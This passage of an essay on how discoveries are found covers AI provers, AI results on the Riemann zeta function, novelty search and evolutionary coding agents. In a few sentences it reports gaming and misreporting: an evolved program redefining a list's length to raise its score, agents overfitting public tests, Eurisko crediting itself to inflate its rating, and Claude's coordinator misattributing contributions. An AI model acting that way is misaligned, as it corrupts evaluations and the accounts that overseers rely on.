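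*Aristotle* (2025) presents another prover that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by breaking problems into lemmas and reusing the ones it had solved. It takes the similarity between the two systems as a sign that this kind of decomposition is crucial. But the systems had other features in common, including a separate program for geometry and training on feedback from Lean. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold level that year, with solutions in ordinary language that human judges marked. A better test would remove the lemma step and change nothing else, as the AlphaGeometry comparison does with the step that adds points.

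These provers often find a rough argument before they split the problem, and the lemmas then mainly help to complete and check it. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) trains one model to turn a proof in ordinary language into a Lean outline, while another works through the lemmas one at a time in Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2025, used a large general model to write the outline and a much smaller one to fill in the gaps.

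A prover can still change its outline after a proof attempt fails. *MechMath* (2026) describes a prover that tries to write a complete proof, replaces any part that Lean rejects with a placeholder, and treats each placeholder as a new subgoal. Once it has proved the subgoals, it puts their proofs in place of the placeholders. On one problem from the 2025 Olympiad, it found a gap between the sixth and seventh steps of the informal argument and added two intermediate statements. The failed proof showed which subquestions to ask, much as the counterexamples did for Lakatos's students.

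Other systems invent problems to practise on. DeepSeek used subgoals from its outlines as extra training problems. Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025) trained a model both to pose conjectures and to prove them, rewarding it for conjectures that it could only just prove. Given a very hard problem, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof generates many variations on it and trains on those first. Some variations may be useful lemmas or reveal a method that works for the original, but the system learns from the others too.

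### Claude's result on the Riemann zeta function

Olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody already knows. In 2026 AI systems also proved major results that nobody had known how to prove, including three about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all of these points lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers, except for some that are easy to describe.

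By August 2026, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line. Anthropic then announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and one instance of Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 others. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which are words or parts of words. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

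Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, describes a set-up much like factored cognition. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It wrote a brief for each worker. The worker saw only that brief and the files it named, and sent back a report. Unlike in factored cognition, the workers had far more than 15 minutes, and the two who made the main discoveries each worked for over three hours. Of the 60 workers the coordinator launched, 30 made attempts at the hypothesis that failed or went unused, 13 checked other workers' results, and only two supplied the central ideas.

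The first of those two workers received a brief that pointed in the wrong direction. The coordinator asked it to use the primes to build a matrix, or table of numbers, and study the signs of its eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from the matrix. The hope was that the negative eigenvalues would limit how many zeros could lie off the line. The worker found no negative eigenvalues at all in the ranges it calculated, and concluded that this approach could not give a useful limit. It then looked at the positive eigenvalues instead:

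- Each different zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue.
- Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one.
- Suppose there are 100 zeros, and a calculation with primes shows that there are at least 75 positive eigenvalues. If p pairs lie off the line, at most 100 − 2p zeros lie on it, so there are at most 100 − p positive eigenvalues.
- Therefore p is at most 25, and at least 50 different zeros lie on the line.

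A worker who answered only the question in the brief would have reported a dead end. To make the discovery, the worker had to be free to replace that question with a better one, which a strict system of isolated subquestions might not allow.

Sumner then told the coordinator to improve the result from a half to two thirds. The coordinator briefed a second worker and suggested an approach that another worker later showed could not succeed. After a little over three hours, the second worker came up with a different idea, a general inequality about matrices with a five-line proof. The coordinator gave the inequality without its proof to yet another worker, who found an independent proof in under two minutes.

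Finding the lemma therefore took roughly a hundred times as long as proving it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first worker also had to read background material and run experiments, while the second knew that the statement was probably true. Even so, it is a rare direct measurement of the difficulty that the cut rule hides. Once someone states the right lemma, a worker with very little time and no context may be able to do the rest.

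Sumner's messages mattered even though they contained little mathematics. One worker had found an obstacle to an earlier approach, and the coordinator left it alone for twelve hours. Then Sumner, a human, sent a message that anyone could have written, asking for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator looked at the obstacle again and used it to write the brief that led to the first discovery.

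Anthropic says that Claude combined recent work on pairs of zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett, in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. A combination of existing work can also be a new idea. Before any of these results, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a new technique is arguably a hundred different things put together in some way.

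Youness Lamzouri, another number theorist, later confirmed Claude's result in a more intuitive way and extended it, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*. His work suggests people may find a better way to split up a problem after a machine has found an answer.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. It says that all the zeros in question lie at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip known to contain them. Nobody had established any such distance until October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof.

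Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the AI proof relies on hidden connections between old ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI's paper does contain a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers satisfy certain conditions. But OpenAI's paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

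Two number theorists, Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, had developed some of the tools for a different problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn called their appearance in the proof "unexpected". The experts who knew these tools best had not predicted this use, so the relevant subquestion was hard to see even with a thorough knowledge of the tools.

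This is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide up the search. A field with 1,000 known methods has 499,500 pairs of methods, and a large system could give each pair to a different worker to check whether the two could be usefully combined. There are about 166 million triples. It is harder to judge which pairs deserve more than a quick look. OpenAI's first paper on the result is 199 pages long, and for much of that work a promising combination might have looked just like a bad one.

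People also contributed ideas to later work on the problem. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026), a proof from November, began with an idea from a person who had an OpenAI model write the first version and then improved it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof passed every computer check, though mathematicians are still working out a readable version.

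Alpöge did much more to steer this search than Sumner had in August. He had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He writes that he found two quite different ideas in a "toy setting", a simpler situation where he could see how they worked together, and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him.

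The model for the proof was Sergei Stepanov's proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point. For example, (x − 1)² has a zero of multiplicity two at x = 1, which you can detect because its derivative, 2(x − 1), is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was hard to see what could replace multiplicity.

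Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, a standard way to turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift in a chain takes the place of some extra multiplicity. Claude suggested that, for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or about a thousand for numbers up to a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as the one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of other surprises like it.

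Neither contribution looks much like an answer to an isolated subquestion. Alpöge's choice of a toy setting drew on years of preparation, and Claude's suggestion made sense only after he had steered the work towards theta lifts. A tree of workers might have been able to pass all this context along in writing. But the earliest dated step in Alpöge's timeline is 6 October, more than six weeks before the announcement, and he says some of the most important parts involved "incredible confusion".

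### Who thought of what?

These accounts of the search are less reliable than the proofs. Alpöge asked Claude to compile the timeline afterwards, and expects to have to correct some of it. He admits that he is paraphrasing Claude's summary in the areas where Claude is the expert, and that his paraphrase might make no sense.

OpenAI has published even less about how its models found their results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems in its October collection. The quasi-Riemann proof did not come from the standard procedure that produced most of the others, so it is hard to know how much computation or human guidance it involved. According to Willison (2026), a model wrote an account of how each of ten earlier proofs was developed, based on reasoning that OpenAI has not published. Henry Yuen, an expert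 on one of those problems, calls the account of its proof "interesting but opaque" in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*.

A tidy account can also make a discovery look easier than it was. Litt warned that people often read a finished proof and decide that the problem wasn't so hard. It is easy to see in retrospect that the worker in August should have counted positive eigenvalues instead of negative ones, or that the matchstick in a plus sign should be turned.

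The August run has the best records of the three, but even there the coordinator misattributed two contributions. It credited one referee with a repair that another had proposed, and a third referee with a simplification that the second worker had made before that referee read the report. The logs were enough to correct both errors, but not to determine whether the coordinator thought of its most fruitful brief independently or was prompted by notes from an earlier session, which it had read at the start.

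## When does aiming at the goal make it harder to reach?

In the August run on the zeta function, the worker that made the first discovery had to drop the aim in its brief to do so. Computer scientists have measured how much a goal can hinder evolutionary search, in which a program makes many candidate solutions, keeps the best, changes those at random and repeats.

Suppose you breed robots to escape a maze, and you judge each one by how close it is to the exit when its time runs out. Each robot starts ten metres from the exit. One corridor leads straight towards the exit but ends at a wall one metre short. The only way out starts in the opposite direction and takes the robot 14 metres from the exit before the route turns back. If you always keep the robots that finish closest, you will soon have a population that drives into the dead end, and you will have discarded the robots that were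 starting to learn the real route.

Closeness to the exit is then a deceptive objective, meaning that improving it leads the search away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap. You have to push your fingers together before you can free them, even though pulling them apart seems like the way out.

If you knew the real route, you could reward robots for reaching the first corner, then the second, and so on, which researchers call incremental evolution. Lehman and Stanley point out that for an ambitious goal it may be impossible to work out the stepping stones beforehand. The same objection applies to factored cognition, where the stepping stones are subquestions.

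### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for doing something new:

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which in the maze is simply the place where it finishes.
2. Compare that behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The robot's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ: ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k.
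3. If the novelty is above a set threshold, add the robot to the archive.
4. Breed from the robots with the highest novelty, with random changes, and repeat.
5. Stop when a robot happens to reach the exit.

In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between two finishing points. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. If they finished 10, 11 and 12 units away, it scores about 122. Once a hundred robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there scores almost zero.

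Lehman and Stanley compared this with selecting for closeness to the exit and with selecting at random. A small neural network steered each robot, and everything except the selection rule stayed the same:

| Maze | Runs solved, selecting for novelty | Runs solved, selecting for closeness | Runs solved, selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
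| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, aiming at the exit worked no better than ignoring the results. A solver can gain a lot from a reliable sign that a partial choice is right, as in Korf's puzzle, but the sign in the maze was unreliable.

Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Rewarding distance may produce robots that fall over as far forward as possible. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the robots run out of ways to fall, and then they have to stay up for a while to do anything new.

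These results don't show how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive. In the medium maze, which also has dead ends, selecting for closeness always worked, though it took about three times as many trials as novelty search. Novelty search can also fail. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times in the hard maze but only 24 times in an extremely hard one.

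Still, the results bear on the third premise of the argument against factored cognition, that nobody can reliably pick out the useful steps without an understanding that comes late. That may be true, but a search can still succeed without anyone picking them out, as long as it keeps enough different steps and can recognise the goal when it gets there. In the hard maze, such a search took about 35,000 trials on average to reach the goal.

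### Images that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder is a website where people breed pictures, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions. The user picks the pictures that appeal to her from a set of 15 and gets a new set of altered copies. She can publish a picture, and other users can continue from it. In this way users produced recognisable cars, dolphins, butterflies and a skull, although the community as a whole was not aiming at anything.

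Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six of these pictures and tried to evolve them again on purpose. They used the same software, but replaced the user with a score for how closely each picture resembled the target. They made 20 attempts at each target, and each attempt could run for 30,000 generations of 150 pictures:

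| Target | Generations in which users found it | Successful attempts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Users found the skull after going through about 1,110 pictures (74 × 15), while each attempt to find it again went through 4.5 million and failed.

The score measured resemblance well enough to guide an easier search. When the researchers supplied the right network for the simple pattern and left only five numbers to adjust, 19 of 20 attempts succeeded. They think the harder searches failed because they rewarded resemblance at all. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users kept them because they liked them. A more accurate score would have rejected the doughnut sooner. Woolley and Stanley conclude that a stepping stone need not resemble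 the goal, so a measure of distance to the goal may not identify the steps that lead there.

Even the successful attempts produced worse networks, with about 26 connections on average compared with 7 in the original crescent. Rewarding resemblance tends to make the search patch one part of the picture at a time, so it never finds the simple overall structure. The patched version would also be harder to develop into something else.

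An important weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose the targets after users had found them. Shuffling a pack of cards into some order takes a few seconds, but nobody can expect to get the same order by shuffling again. A skull is less arbitrary than an order of cards, because people recognise it and care about it. But Woolley and Stanley say that users who arrive with a particular picture in mind often find Picbreeder frustrating, and that re-evolving the skull from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person. So following your interest is a good way to find something, but Picbreeder gives little reason to think that you will find the thing you need.

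This is awkward for factored cognition. Suppose a worker is given 15 pictures and asked, "Which of these would be most useful for making a skull?" She has no reason to choose the doughnut. If she is asked, "Which is the most interesting?", she might well choose it, but then the tree she belongs to may return a butterfly instead of a skull. Someone who needs a proof of a particular theorem can't accept a proof of a different one, however attractive it is.

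### Keeping many stepping stones

Later methods keep a goal but protect candidates that currently look bad. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced one called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations of features into cells. The program keeps the best robot it has found in each cell. It repeatedly picks one of these robots at random and makes an altered copy. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the copy performs better than the robot already there. Robots compete only within a cell, so a tall, heavy robot is never discarded because a short, light one performs better.

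Mouret and Clune tested this on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on a grid of eight pixels. In 20 runs of each method, the best network from MAP-Elites performed better on average than the best from an ordinary search that selected only for performance. They then traced the ancestors of four networks that MAP-Elites had kept. Each network's ancestors came from many regions of the map, so a search confined to the network's final region might never have found it. Mouret and Clune described these results as preliminary.

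Go-Explore applies a similar idea to video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of traps and must do many things right before scoring any points. A program that learns from its score gets almost no information, and may lose track of promising places it reached earlier. Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), stores every new kind of situation it meets and a way to get back to it. It then picks a stored situation, returns to it, and tries random actions from there. The researchers trained a second program on the best routes, and it averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program and 4,753 for an average person.

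*Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, describes exploration as "decomposed" into returning and then exploring. This splits up the search rather than the problem, which is what a tree of subquestions splits up. You can choose these two steps without knowing anything about how to win the game.

### What the designer has to know

All these methods need a description of behaviour, and somebody has to choose it. This leads to the main objections to searching for novelty.

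The first concerns the size of the space of possible behaviours. With two outer walls removed, the robots in the hard maze could keep reaching new places outside it without learning anything about the maze, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Mouret and Clune also say that it works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. But a longer description of behaviour doesn't necessarily make novelty search less effective. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run instead of once at the end, novelty search in the enclosed maze did about as well as before. The number of easy but useless ways to be different seems to be what matters. Mathematics has an endless supply of these, since anyone can keep writing down new true equations.

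Many researchers have therefore combined novelty with an objective. MAP-Elites, for example, keeps the population varied by grouping candidates into cells according to their features, then keeps the best performer in each cell. It did better than a search for performance alone, which suggests that an objective is useful as long as it doesn't make every candidate compete with every other.

A more serious objection is that the description can contain much of the solution. Lehman and Stanley described robots by where they finished, which is what matters in a maze. When they described each robot by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots equally far from the exit now counted as the same, even on opposite sides of it, so a robot in a dead end could keep a useful one elsewhere from counting as new.

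Go-Explore shows how much the description can matter. The version above compared shrunken pictures of the screen to determine whether two situations were the same. Ecoffet and colleagues then used knowledge of which differences were important in the game, and had the program compare the room, the player's position, the level and the keys the player was holding. The average score rose to 1,731,645, about 40 times higher.

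Novelty search still requires you to choose which differences between behaviours matter, but a rough idea is enough. This is easier than choosing subquestions for the maze, which would require knowing the route. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical, which left only 16 distinct behaviours. Novelty search still found the exit, after about three times as many trials.

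But when a problem needs insight, people may lack even a rough idea of what matters. On the mutilated chessboard, you could build an archive of partial layouts and sort them by where the dominoes lie. The archive would fill with thousands of different layouts, but sorting them by position wouldn't lead anyone to the colours of the squares.

### Systems that use language models

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model can propose changes that make sense, which lets evolutionary search work on much larger programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Google DeepMind. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system stores programs in a database inspired partly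 by MAP-Elites (*ThetaEvolve*, 2025).

AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply matrices of 54 sizes using fewer multiplications. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that it improved on the best known method for 14 sizes and equalled it for 38. For two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. AlphaEvolve's objective is fixed because it cannot change the evaluator.

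This success may not come mainly from the evolutionary method. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that on problems about mathematical bounds, simple methods did about as well as complex ones if they searched the same space. The choice of space and the expert knowledge people put in the prompt mattered far more, which is also the lesson of Go-Explore.

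Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds of search. The best program from a run was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks. Most of the other edits were on branches that led nowhere. Those edits weren't necessarily wasted, because nobody knew beforehand which branches would succeed. Repeated work is harder to justify, and about 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

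Pelleriti and colleagues also found that the systems spent most of their effort adjusting numbers in the code, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. Higher scores did not always reflect real progress, since on programming contest problems two of the four systems often improved on the public tests while getting worse on the hidden ones.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the program that makes the changes. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, and has the agent rewrite its own code. It archives every new version that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent. Agents with higher scores or fewer offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

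In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. Twice in its line of descent, an agent had scored lower than its parent. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent, and it did worse. The test problems, the underlying language model, and the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents all stay fixed.

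*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to measure directly how good a stepping stone is. It ranks an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can rank highly if its descendants do well. But the system has to produce and test some descendants first, and the scores still come from a fixed set of coding problems.

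*AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) gives the language model more freedom between evaluations. Each agent has one file for the program it is trying to improve and another for experiments. The evaluator never scores the second file, so an agent can test a hunch there without lowering its score. Each agent also sees a MAP-Elites grid of its own earlier programs and, from time to time, the best programs from neighbouring agents searching in parallel. The scoring method and the features of the grid are still fixed before the search begins.

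Language models can also take the place of Picbreeder's users. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier systems that use them to judge what people would find interesting. The fixed standard is then the model's judgment of what is interesting, which is based on what people have written so far. That standard might work well for choosing pictures but poorly for exploring a field that doesn't exist yet.

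In AlphaEvolve and AgenticEvolve, a person still has to specify what counts as progress, and working that out can take a lot of exploration too. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians did not expect to get an experiment's set-up right on the first try. One found that a program had redefined the length of a list to get a better score. They often started a short run, saw what went wrong and changed the evaluator before starting again, so the objective was fixed only within each run.

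One mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. Counting slices didn't show whether the search was getting closer, so the mathematician asked about partial scores. The natural choice was to reward solutions that cut most of the edges, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so a search that kept improving at cutting nearly all the edges might lead to a dead end. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones.

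## Where do good research questions come from?

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve knew what problem they wanted to solve and had to work out how to score an answer. But researchers often start without a problem. Psychologists use the term "problem finding" for discovering or formulating a problem, as distinct from solving one that someone else has supplied. If the two need different abilities, a tree of workers who are good at answering questions might still be bad at choosing them.

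### Deciding what to draw

In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 young men at a Chicago art school each draw a still life. Csikszentmihalyi's collection *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014) reprints their 1971 report, which they followed with a book, *The Creative Vision*, in 1976. Each student found 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a gear shift and a velvet hat. He arranged some of them on a second table and drew whatever he liked. An observer recorded three things before he started to draw:

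- how many objects he handled;
- how unusual his choices were compared with those of the other students;
- how thoroughly he explored the objects, from simply moving them to looking through the lens or folding the hat into different shapes.

Each student got a point for every measure on which he was above the median. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. A student's points had a correlation of 0.54 with the originality of his drawing and 0.28 with its craftsmanship, though the second figure could easily be chance in such a small group. So students who explored more before drawing tended to produce more original work, but not clearly more skilful work.

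Some of the other measures are less convincing. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi used photographs to work out how late the final structure of each drawing appeared, and this had almost no relation to originality (0.08). Yet in the introduction to his collection, Csikszentmihalyi illustrates the study by saying that experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their first strokes. A score for how far the drawing departed from the objects on the table was much more strongly related to originality (0.61). But that score partly described the finished drawing. A judge may find a drawing original because it includes something that wasn't on the table, however the artist thought of it.

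The judges also agreed only weakly, and one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned against concluding that touching more objects causes originality. They treated handling objects as a visible sign of exploration that an artist usually does in his head.

The psychologist Keith Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, describes the follow-up in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them. Those who had explored more were much more successful as artists, and eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art.

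After 18 years, however, some of the most promising students were working in real estate or renovating houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. In the wider study, women had done better than men on creativity tests, and their teachers had judged them more promising. Yet 18 years later none of the women was known professionally, while at least six of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that success depends heavily on whether other people in a field accept someone's work. Career success is therefore a poor measure of how good someone was at finding problems.

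### Two searches at once

Scientists have less freedom than artists because evidence can prove them wrong. The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar described scientific discovery as a search through two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Scientists use a hypothesis to help them choose an experiment, then use the result to help them choose which hypothesis to consider next.

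They tested this with BigTrak, a toy tank that follows a list of typed instructions such as "forward 1" or "fire 1". In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught 20 university students every key except RPT and asked them to find out what RPT did. When the user types RPT and then a number N, the tank repeats the last N instructions once. Seventeen of the students first assumed that N was the number of repetitions, because the number after most other keys sets how much of that action the tank performs.

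Some experiments were much more informative than others:

- **"Forward 1, RPT 1"** makes the tank go forward twice, as almost every hypothesis predicts.
- **"Forward 1, fire 1, right 15, RPT 2"** makes the tank fire and turn a second time. Of the eight hypotheses that students commonly proposed, only the correct one predicts this.

Nineteen of the 20 students found the rule, taking an average of 20 minutes and 18 programs. Dunbar and Klahr called 13 of the 20 students Experimenters. When their first hypotheses failed, these students stopped stating hypotheses and varied the length of the program and the value of N until an informative program revealed the rule. They ran an average of six experiments this way. The other seven were Theorists. They noticed that the tank sometimes repeated one step and sometimes the whole program, so N couldn't be a count of repetitions of some fixed unit. They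 then thought of a different role for N without needing to see an informative program.

In a second study, ten other students listed every way they thought the key might work before trying it. Five included the correct rule. The other five found it only after running an informative program, so exploration made up for not having the idea at first.

This is encouraging for factored cognition. A program can have at most 15 instructions before RPT, and N can't be more than 99, so there are only about 1,500 combinations of program length and N, and a large tree could try every one.

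People can learn from an informative experiment only if they can make sense of its result. Dunbar and Klahr gave the same task to 22 children aged 8 to 11 with some programming experience. About 17% of the children's experiments were of the most informative type, the same proportion as for the adults, but only two children found the rule. The other 20 never considered that N might select which instructions to repeat. Some decided the tank repeated the program N − 1 times, and others that N did nothing. Children who saw the last two steps repeated sometimes concluded that the key always repeated two steps. When earlier results contradicted their rule, they said the tank usually worked that way.

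A tree of workers could make the same mistake if each worker saw only one result and had to fit it to the current hypothesis. Each explanation might be reasonable by itself, but nobody would notice that together they were becoming implausible.

Real research also lacks a fixed set of experiments. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two spaces to the model, one of ways to represent the data and one of general types of experiment. A scientist may have to invent a type of experiment before they can ask which experiment of that type to run.

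In the 1990s Dunbar spent a year observing molecular biology laboratories and recording their meetings. He found that more than half of the results were unexpected. Scientists usually blamed the method at first, then looked for a new explanation when the surprises continued. They often found one in discussion with colleagues, by comparing the result with something one of them knew about another gene or organism. Many of their new questions therefore came from answers to earlier ones, and anyone who reported only that a prediction had failed would have left out the most useful part of the result.

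### Is problem finding just more problem solving?

Klahr and Dunbar built their model on the work of Herbert Simon, who thought that finding a problem was a kind of problem solving. He and his colleagues wrote programs that rediscovered scientific laws. One of them, BACON, looked for patterns in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. It then treated the result as a new quantity and continued until it found one that stayed constant.

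Here is how those rules lead to Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to go round it (P). Both are measured relative to the Earth's:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

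Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that the programmers had given BACON these columns because they already knew a law connected them, and that they had also given it the means of describing the law. He wrote that a bright high school student with the same help could find the law too, and nobody would call the student creative. Socrates gave the boy in the *Meno* a similar advantage by choosing which lines to draw.

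BACON also could not choose which problems to work on. Csikszentmihalyi asked why Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, had bothered to inspect his leftover Petri dishes when thousands of other scientists did not. Simon gave a partial answer, that Fleming followed an ordinary rule of problem solving, which is to watch for anything that violates your expectations. But that rule explains what Fleming did with the mould better than it explains why he was inspecting the dishes. Csikszentmihalyi also pointed to the many excellent students who arrive at graduate school after 17 years of solving problems and then can't find an interesting one for a thesis. He admitted that there was little hard evidence that finding problems and solving them need different kinds of thinking.

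Csikszentmihalyi was right about BACON, but a program could easily choose its own variables from a list. Given 20 astronomical measurements instead of two, it could test all 190 pairs for a simple law, though someone would still have to think of the 20 measurements. Simon's view is therefore more plausible when there is already a list of candidates to search than when making the list is the hard part. The study of art students doesn't settle the matter, because both sides would expect people who explore more possibilities to find more original ones.

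### Programs that chose their own concepts

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) had no particular problem to solve. It started with elementary concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics suggested new concepts, experiments and conjectures, while others rated how interesting the results were. AM worked on whatever had the highest rating. It arrived at numbers, then at prime numbers, and then at some famous conjectures about them.

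One of its steps began with a definition of when two lists are equal. Their first items must be equal, and so must the rest of the lists, which the program checks in the same way. If you delete the condition about first items, the program only checks that both lists run out at the same time, so it now tests whether they have the same length, which is a number.

Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, tried to explain why AM's simple method did so well at first and then stopped producing new ideas. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists and mathematical functions. They argued that a small change to such a program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics, so AM's early success owed much to the choice of language. As AM's concepts became more complicated, their definitions grew longer, and small changes were more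 likely to produce nonsense. AM also couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it reached, where its original ones were less useful.

Lenat's next program, which he describes in *EURISKO*, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. This was harder than adding another subject for the program to study, because a small change to a long heuristic usually ruined it. Lenat had to write the heuristics in a new language that divided them into small, meaningful parts. Eurisko's successes included a fleet, designed with a good deal of guidance from Lenat, that won a national wargame tournament. The program also produced a heuristic that only added its own name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries, which gave it a very high rating.

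Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that the promise of AM "was not borne out", since no automated super-mathematicians followed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM's behaviour was new and interesting but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible and fits the later experience with Go-Explore, which also owed much of its success to a well-chosen description. But testing it properly would have meant running AM's heuristics on concepts written in a less suitable language.

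### Research ideas from language models

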